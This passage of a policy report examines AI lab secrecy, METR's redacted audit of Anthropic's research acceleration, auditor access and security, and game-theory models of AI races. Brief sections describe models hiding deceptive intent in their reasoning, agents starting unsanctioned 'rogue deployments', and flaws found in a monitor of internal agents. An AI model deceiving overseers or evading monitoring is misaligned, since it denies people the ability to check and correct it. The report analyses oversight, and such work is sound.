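Vetted recipients could still suppress a warning that would slow the work, because they too might want the company or the government to keep its lead. They would also be the kind of small, closed group that worried Kokotajlo. One safeguard would be to require them to publish, within a fixed time, whether they had found a serious danger and whether the company had dealt with it, without revealing the technique. Another would be to let the employee take the warning to a second recipient, such as a committee of Congress, if the first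 did nothing.

Employees who are unsure whether they have anything to report need a less formal option. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps insiders at AI companies, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets them anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Their answers can help an employee decide whether to go further, but the experts cannot check evidence they aren't allowed to see.

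Companies could also do more without a new law. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule would specify the approved organisations, what employees may share with each, and who settles doubtful cases and how quickly. If OpenAI already had such a rule, publishing it would let outsiders compare it with the researchers' account.

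## How much can an outside auditor check when a company is guarding its lead?

A company that strictly forbids taking its secrets out can still let outsiders inspect them. An external auditor, which companies also call an evaluator or assessor, is an outside body that examines a company's models or practices. Secrecy can limit what an auditor sees, what it concludes and what it may publish. An auditor that never sees the key evidence may be wrong without knowing it. One that depends on the company's goodwill may understate a problem it finds. If the company controls only publication, the auditor's verdict may be right, but nobody else can check it.

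Much of the public evidence about these limits comes from METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to examine the Hugging Face break-in. METR has worked with several leading companies and usually publishes the terms of that work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than outsiders expect. But estimating it depends on some of the information that a company has most reason to hide from its rivals.

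METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR says it also saw measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

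METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result, and METR is unsure how far gains on them carry over to open-ended work. Most but not all of the team agreed with the conclusion.

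The part of the argument that METR could publish relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before:

- In the main analysis, it rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.
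- With models from all developers included, it was 1.4.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices of which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

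METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result. An auditor that only asked employees how much faster they felt could have published a badly misleading number.

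Midway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so its later publications could not provide one.

### Why did Anthropic redact the evidence?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measurements, estimates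 of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This would be a problem even if everyone trusted METR completely, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same figures. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but readers cannot tell how much the hidden evidence narrowed METR's uncertainty, or whether some of it was evidence against acceleration.

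Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It could have had either a commercial or a safety reason for doing this. A competitor that learned which techniques had worked, or what was holding Anthropic back, could save months of experiments and narrow Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a company that believes AI is advancing dangerously fast has a safety reason not to help others speed up.

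Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, called the redacted details commercially sensitive and said they could show other labs how to go faster. In Brinsa's account, McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

A training technique is useful to any well-equipped developer, so there are both safety and competitive reasons to redact it. Information about bottlenecks is harder to judge. If progress depends mainly on computing power, for example, disclosing this would show rivals what to buy, but it would also help the public judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. A safety-minded company would have to weigh the public's need to know against the help to rivals, while a company guarding its lead would redact the information without weighing the two.

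Anthropic's motive would also affect who else it lets see the full version. A government office that doesn't build models can't use the evidence to overtake Anthropic, and it might be able to act on a warning. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. If Anthropic is worried that a faster race would be dangerous, it has good reason to voluntarily show the evidence to a few such readers who can keep it secure. Refusing all of them would be easier to explain as an attempt to protect its lead or avoid regulation.

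Anthropic had faced a similar conflict earlier in 2026, when its Mythos Preview model turned out to be much more capable than its predecessors. The company attributed the gains to human research and said its most direct evidence was interviews with the people involved. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it called this the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details were sensitive for its research. Outside reviewers received more detail. In both cases, the best evidence about whether AI was driving the progress also partly revealed how Anthropic had achieved it.

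### A public report and a private one

METR's work at Anthropic also covered the company's August 2026 risk report, which had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used private figures to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

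The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate, but it made Anthropic look more clearly below an important threshold than it was. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under Anthropic's policy, a company reaches the threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers of the public report would conclude that Anthropic had not reached this threshold, although the private report suggested that it might have.

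In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

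Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's reviews may have had some influence, but the week they were published, Anthropic had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

This is a strong case for letting auditors read private versions. METR needed access to confidential figures to find the problem, but could explain it to the public without giving away much of competitive value, since the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" reveals no training technique.

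METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

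The February report relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic did not publish. In its updated review, METR said it had not examined whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An auditor can therefore find real errors in a company's argument without assessing whether the secrecy around it is justified, if no one asks for that assessment.

### Have access terms improved?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage by its models in October 2025, it received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). In early 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer who sees both versions of a report can tell readers whether the company removed anything that would change their minds. But Anthropic chose the questions in these reviews, because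 METR was reviewing arguments that Anthropic had written.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down. Each company answered METR's questions in private, and none had the right to approve the public report.

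The terms of METR's work have varied since then, even at one company.

| Arrangement | What the auditor received | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models and private information about their use and monitoring | Redaction of its own information, and the option to withdraw silently |
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, published September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Review and editing of METR's summary, which METR then signed off |
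| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal research data and about fifteen interviews | Redaction of any non-public information, and refusal of individual requests |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Access within a scope agreed with each assessor | Redaction of confidential information, and requests to delay publication |

The most important weakness of the four-company pilot was that a company could withdraw for any reason at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have announced it. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company left after seeing what METR had found. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

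Anthropic announced broader access in October 2026, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of "certain sensitive findings". But in the November assessment, its right to redact covered all non-public information. What a company may redact matters more than whether it calls that right a veto. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its conclusion, but it could remove most of the best evidence for it.

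OpenAI followed in November with its four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, subject to redactions and possible delays. Using four assessors reduces the dependence on one organisation's judgement only if their scopes overlap. If each examines a different part of the company, every finding still comes from a single outside body. A delay can matter as much as a redaction when models improve every few months, because a warning that arrives after the next release may be of little use.

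An auditor can run some checks with very little information about how a company trains its models. In 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents. METR's *Updates* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. Competition and safety concerns would both lead a company to restrict the details of an unfixed flaw, but they give it little reason to keep an auditor from looking for one.

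### Can an auditor that needs access stay independent?

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, though companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A company therefore can't easily threaten METR's income, but it can refuse to invite METR back.

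METR said in its four-company report that the need for good working relationships had influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Those are reasonable standards for an accusation, but an auditor that didn't need to work with the companies again might have applied them less strictly. METR also noted in November that its criticism of Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

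An auditor's staff can have conflicts of interest too. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The problem is likely to recur, because frontier companies want to hire people who can judge their research. A company's own staff may also hesitate to speak to auditors if they think they could lose their jobs for it, as the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October have warned.

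METR still published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, in May and again in November. But a company that dislikes such findings can stop taking part in voluntary audits, and the public has no protection against that.

### What auditors see of a model's hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model, partly for competitive advantage, which made the model harder to check from outside. A model might write in its reasoning that it is being tested, or that it plans to deceive the user, and then give a harmless answer. An auditor who sees only the answer, or a summary that leaves out those statements, could miss the problem.

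Companies have since shown auditors much more than they show customers. All four participants in METR's early-2026 pilot provided the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days.

Giving auditors restricted access to a model's hidden reasoning is a fairly good compromise between keeping it from rivals and letting someone check it for deception. A rival needs a large number of transcripts to train a competing model, and a company can notice if an auditor's account starts to collect them on that scale. METR also treats hidden reasoning as sensitive data and restricts it to people who need it.

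Time is a harder limit. Suppose a model reveals a dangerous intention in one task in 10,000, and an auditor has time to read the reasoning from 2,000 tasks. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 30,000 tasks it would be about 95 per cent. An auditor could choose tasks more likely to bring out the behaviour, but a short test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a rare behaviour is absent. The reasoning may also leave out some of what led the model to its answer.

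### The withheld cryptography findings

In December 2026 an outside agency confirmed a different kind of secret within days. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies had told the US government first. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use.

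The safety reason for withholding these methods is much clearer than the one for withholding METR's evidence. Anyone who learned them, even someone without an AI company, might be able to attack systems that people still rely on. The secrecy can also end once those systems have switched to stronger cryptography. Information about how to do AI research faster has no similar end point, although it loses value as other developers discover the same things.

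The findings were also easier to confirm, because an algorithm either has a weakness or doesn't, and a competent cryptographer who sees the argument can check it. METR had to judge several kinds of incomplete evidence, so confirmation by a second body would have meant less. A second body could still have said whether it read the redacted evidence in the same way, but nobody has published such an opinion.

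The confirmation has limits. Britain's cybersecurity agency is part of GCHQ, the intelligence service that intercepts communications, so it has its own interest in knowing about weaknesses in other countries' encryption before they become public. The public also has to take the agency's word. But the agency doesn't compete with Anthropic or OpenAI and doesn't need their permission to keep operating, which puts it in a stronger position than a nonprofit that depends on invitations.

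### From a pledge to a standard

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, one of the signatories, they pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". METR's arrangements show that this wording could cover an auditor that tests a finished model for ten days and lets the company edit the summary, or one that spends eleven weeks with the company's internal data. A pledge to hold audits means little until someone specifies what the auditor may see and publish.

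*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes such a standard. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper says public transparency alone isn't enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

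The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to much existing outside testing. AAL-4 is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

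By this measure, METR's work at Anthropic went well beyond a basic model test, since it covered internal records and interviews over several months. It was still far from the top of the scale, because Anthropic could refuse requests and drop a planned check, and METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all of its data. METR had conceded after its first review in 2025 that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, but an audit can't establish a company's honesty if it works only when the company is honest.

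Even when the evidence remains secret, a published label of this kind would show readers whether an auditor had chosen its own samples, whether the company could refuse requests, and who had final control over the text. Disclosing those facts would not help rivals. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has also argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second auditor can run the same test or read the same redacted figures, the public has two independent judgements to rely on.

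### Is every auditor a new route for theft?

Companies have a serious security objection to giving auditors deep access. An auditor that knows a developer's training methods, or has an account on an unreleased model, is one more target for attackers. An auditor that works with several rival developers is an especially attractive target, because a thief could learn about all of them in one place. The auditor could also accidentally pass information from one developer to another.

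METR's own record gives the objection some support. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, after a METR researcher with no sensitive access had put it on a personal cloud machine outside METR's systems. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its legitimate tests also use models heavily and partly because nobody had set a spending limit.

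In May, a group of hackers that seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some outputs from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR (2026) said it believed that no attackers had reached sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses. It then hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased its monitoring.

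These incidents show that auditors can have ordinary security failures while handling other people's secrets, but not that they are worse than the alternatives. The contractors who accessed Mythos Preview without permission worked for data-labelling vendors, which companies use because they need the labour. A developer that accepts the risk from vendors but refuses auditors on security grounds values the vendors' work more than the auditors'.

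METR already applies several of the insider controls that RAND recommends for AI companies. METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename so that colleagues don't learn whose it is. Staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR warns them that they can give information away by betting on a prediction market or by saying they don't have access to something. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which comes from a common audit of whether an organisation has designed suitable security controls. The audit covers a single point in time, so it is weaker evidence of how well the controls work from month to month.

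How much risk an audit adds depends heavily on where the evidence is kept. Suppose a company has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing a set of research secrets, and a third of this risk comes from the 300 employees who can see them. Four auditors also want access.

- If each auditor keeps its own copy, with an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it, the chance that someone loses the secrets rises to 1 − 0.97 × 0.98⁴, or about 10.5 per cent.
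- If each auditor sends six people to read the secrets on the company's machines, and they are as trustworthy as its staff, the 24 extra readers add about 0.08 percentage points, for a total of about 3.1 per cent.

The exact figures apply only to this example, but the difference between them would remain under most reasonable changes to it. An auditor should therefore hold as few copies as possible and protect any it does hold at least as well as the developer does. It seldom needs the weights themselves, since it can query a model, and often read its reasoning, without being able to copy the file. What its staff remember is harder to control, so it would make sense to vet those who see the most valuable research and limit how soon they can work for a competitor.

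Auditors are less independent when they work on the company's premises. A company that owns the computers can see what the auditors open and whom they contact, and a dishonest one could alter records before they arrive. Auditors could reduce these problems by choosing their own samples, comparing records from different teams and interviewing employees without managers present. The company could also agree that only a small security team may read the logs of the auditors' activity, and only to investigate a suspected leak. Cryptographic proofs may eventually let a company demonstrate a few facts about a model without showing it to anyone.

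On-site access also makes it easier to test whether security is a company's real reason for objecting to an audit. If the company is worried about theft, a small vetted team that works on its machines and takes no copies should resolve most of that concern. A company that still refuses probably has another reason, such as fear of what the auditors would report.

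## Does better weight security slow a race or speed it up?

Developers are racing when they care more about building powerful AI before their rivals than about other goals, including safety. Weight security affects both how long a leader stays ahead and how much it gains from being ahead. One of these effects tends to slow a race, and the other tends to speed it up.

The argument that security slows a race is that it gives the leading developer time to make its models safer. If rivals can copy its best model at any moment, the developer has no real lead, and every month of extra testing lets someone else overtake it. With secure weights, it can stop for several months to test and repair a model and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner's case for protecting American secrets depends on this lead. Security also keeps a dangerous model away from people who would run it without any precautions, and from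 rivals who could use it to speed up their own AI research. A theft by such a rival turns a distant competitor into a close one, which gives anyone trying to negotiate a slowdown one more party to persuade.

Better security could speed up a race by giving each side more reason to finish first. If the loser can soon steal whatever the winner builds, winning brings only a short advantage and losing isn't a disaster, so neither side has much reason to spend enormous sums or skip safety tests to win. Strong security makes the winner's advantage last, and leaves the loser facing a rival with much better technology and perhaps much better weapons. It also hides progress, and a state that can't see how far its rival has got may assume the worst and speed up. The rival may then do the same.

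*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts theft among the reasons why racing is less beneficial than its supporters think. The paper starts from the supporters' assumed payoffs, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival races, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It then lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. With these changes, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

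Theft is only one of the reasons given for lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Others are sabotage and the possibility that AI improves too gradually for any single step to be decisive. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but a small change could alter the ranking. If better security raised the payoff even slightly above 3, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did.

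### An invented example

Suppose two rivals each value an exclusive lead at 100, a shared frontier at 40 and losing outright at 0. The loser tries to steal the winner's model and succeeds with probability *p*. A successful theft puts both at the shared frontier. The winner can then expect 100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* and the loser 40*p*, so the gap between winning and losing is 100(1 − *p*). If the winner starts with a six-month lead that a theft would erase, the expected lead is 6(1 − *p*) months.

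| | Weak security (*p* = 0.8) | Strong security (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of winning | 52 | 94 |
| Expected value of losing | 32 | 4 |
| Gap between winning and losing | 20 | 90 |
| Expected lead | 1.2 months | 5.4 months |

Strong security multiplies both the gap and the expected lead by 4.5, because both are proportional to 1 − *p*. The incentive to race and the time available for safety rise together, so the result depends on how much of the lead the winner spends on safety.

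If the winner spends half its lead on safety work, it gets 0.6 months of that work with weak security and 2.7 months with strong security. But the larger prize under strong security may also lead developers to skip safety work during the race. If it leads the winner to drop three months of testing, the winner ends up with 0.3 months less safety work than its normal schedule would have provided. Under weak security, it would have had 0.6 months more than normal. For strong security to beat that, the winner would have to spend more than two-thirds of its lead on safety.

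One side's security also changes the other side's incentives. Suppose only the first rival improves, so that theft succeeds against it with probability 0.1 but still succeeds against the second with probability 0.8. The gap between winning and losing rises from 20 to 62 for the first rival and from 20 to 48 for the second. The second rival's gap grows even though its own security hasn't changed, because it can no longer count on stealing the first rival's model.

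In the example, the loser can catch up only by stealing weights. In practice it can also distil the winner's model, hire its researchers, or use open-weight models, so better weight security would probably change both the prize and the lead by much less than a factor of 4.5.

### Why can knowing more about rivals raise the risk?

The invented example assumes that both sides know who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what happens when they don't. Its model doesn't include theft, but theft and spying affect the size of the lead and what the teams know about each other, the two factors that matter most in the model.

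Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.
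- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to all. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A high *µ* means skill mostly decides the race, while a low *µ* means a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

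With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, has the same chance of winning as any other. Cutting safety would improve that chance only a little, and would make a disaster more likely whenever the team would have won anyway. A team that knows its own capability will cut safety if it is weak, because it probably can't win otherwise. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is fairly unlikely.

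When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from the top two teams being close. The leader sets its safety level at the gap between itself and the second team, divided by *e*, because any higher level would give the second team a reason to overtake. If the gap is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.4. Both options are worth 0.2 on average, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the gap halves, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25. The top two teams are close more often than all the teams are weak, so public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge when skill matters a lot.

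With less enmity, though, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. The risk is lowest throughout when neither team knows any capability, even its own, but real developers know at least something about their own progress.

The model gives some support to weight security, because theft narrows the gap and the accompanying spying reveals who is close. But the chance to steal a winner's model also makes losing less painful, which has the same effect as lower enmity. The payoffs in the invented example correspond to an enmity *e* of about 0.38 with weak security and 0.96 with strong security. If theft also shrinks a capability gap of 0.5 to an expected 0.1 with weak security and 0.45 with strong, the leader's safety level is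 0.26 with weak security and 0.47 with strong. Strong security does better here partly because a winner with a bigger prize has more to lose in a disaster.

That result depends on the generous assumption that the leader expects to suffer fully from any disaster, and so gives up as much of its lead for safety as it can without tempting a rival to overtake it. A company that thinks a disaster very unlikely, or that wants to extend its lead, would behave differently. The teams in the model also never negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

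### When does openness make a race safer?

In the Armstrong model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state ahead by 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if *m* is 6.

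Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead settles it. In one case they plotted, with strong enmity, public knowledge became riskier once decisiveness (*m*) passed about 6. When states know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart see little point in competing hard, but those that are close may cut safety to win. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so public knowledge mostly helps.

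They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing long-range missiles, and the United States couldn't check. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Secrecy had fed fear of a Soviet lead when the United States was actually ahead. By 1961, when Americans learned the truth, the United States had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The American force still grew to more than 1,000 by 1965.

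The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had a similar effect for the opposite reason. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to respond. An American launch failed in December and another succeeded in January. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they aren't a test of it.

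Nobody has measured how decisive an AI race would be. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly and so matter a great deal. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests some movement in this direction, since a six-month lead would now cover about a year of progress at the old pace. But rivals have so far been able to catch up after each new generation of models, which would be unlikely in an extremely decisive race.

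Knowing what a rival's model can do is different from having the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied races in which the loser also deploys the technology, so its carelessness adds to the danger. Both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Stolen weights would put a rival in this position, because it could run a dangerous model immediately. A company that publishes its test results but guards its weights may reassure its rivals without giving them such a model.

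The effect of security also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Theft is one way to catch up, so security helps in these cases. In earlier work by the same group, summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap between highly hostile rivals raised the risk. A hostile rival that is far behind may decide that recklessness is its only chance of winning. Weight security that keeps such a rival behind could therefore make that rival's programme more dangerous.

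### Should rivals be able to steal each other's models?

In a debate on an online AI safety forum, one participant suggested that the best outcome might be for major nations to have access to each other's models. A state that suspects its rival has a decisive model, but can't steal it to find out, may race harder than one that knows what its rival has. The participant compared this with uncertainty about nuclear arsenals. Suppose two equally matched states each see a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. Each may build more weapons to be safe, see the other doing the same, and build even more. If each could check the size of the other's arsenal, they might stop. The participant also thought that states would be less tempted to race ahead if their opponents could catch up almost immediately, but considered this less important than being able to check.

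Another participant replied that stealing a rival's model gives you that model, whereas counting a rival's nuclear weapons doesn't give you any. A stolen model can also help build the next one. The participant imagined a country whose AI can do 90 per cent of the work of AI research. The country needs two more generations of AI to reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task), and each would take about four months at full speed. A rival with the same weights but a fifth of the computing power would need about 20 months per generation.

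Neither side would know those figures exactly. The leader might have to allow for a rival with stolen weights finishing in only five months. Developing a comparable model itself would take the rival at least 12 months longer, giving the leader at least 17 months for safety work and negotiation. The participant who favoured access conceded that spreading such a model would put more of the world's computing power to work on AI research, and found this very worrying.

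The effect of better security on a race depends partly on when the security is introduced. Suppose a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, because it expects to make money and the risk of theft doesn't deter it. A rival state steals the model at once. The leading country's government then imposes extreme security, so nobody can steal later models, but the rival is now close behind and moving much faster. The leading country has to rush towards far more powerful AI to stay in front. If it had imposed the same security earlier, it would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

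On this account, late security is worse than either early security or none. In the invented example, the theft happens while *p* is 0.8 and wipes out the lead. Then *p* falls to 0.1, which makes the next prize worth 90. The two sides are now level, and both have a strong reason to hurry.

Easy theft is a poor thing to rely on for stability, because it would probably end just when the stakes were highest. A supporter of weak security could answer that having to install strong measures in a hurry might force a pause. The participant who raised the point about timing doubted this, and thought that such a pause might come before it was most useful. Other participants expected capable states to get into almost any system that thousands of people use, in which case extreme security may never arrive. But a government that believed a model could decide a war would surely try to lock it down. If it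 waited until then to start, it would be far too late, since SL4 and SL5 would take years to reach.

The debate also produced a compromise in which rivals could let each other query their models without handing over the weights. That would show roughly what a model can do, but a state would struggle to verify that its rival had offered its best model and hadn't weakened it.

### Did Soviet spying calm the nuclear race?

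The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets is the best-known case in which a rival copied a dangerous technology in the middle of a race. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on histories and original records, reports that spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's staff but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, which helped convince Soviet scientists that the design was genuine. They copied it for their first test, in August 1949.

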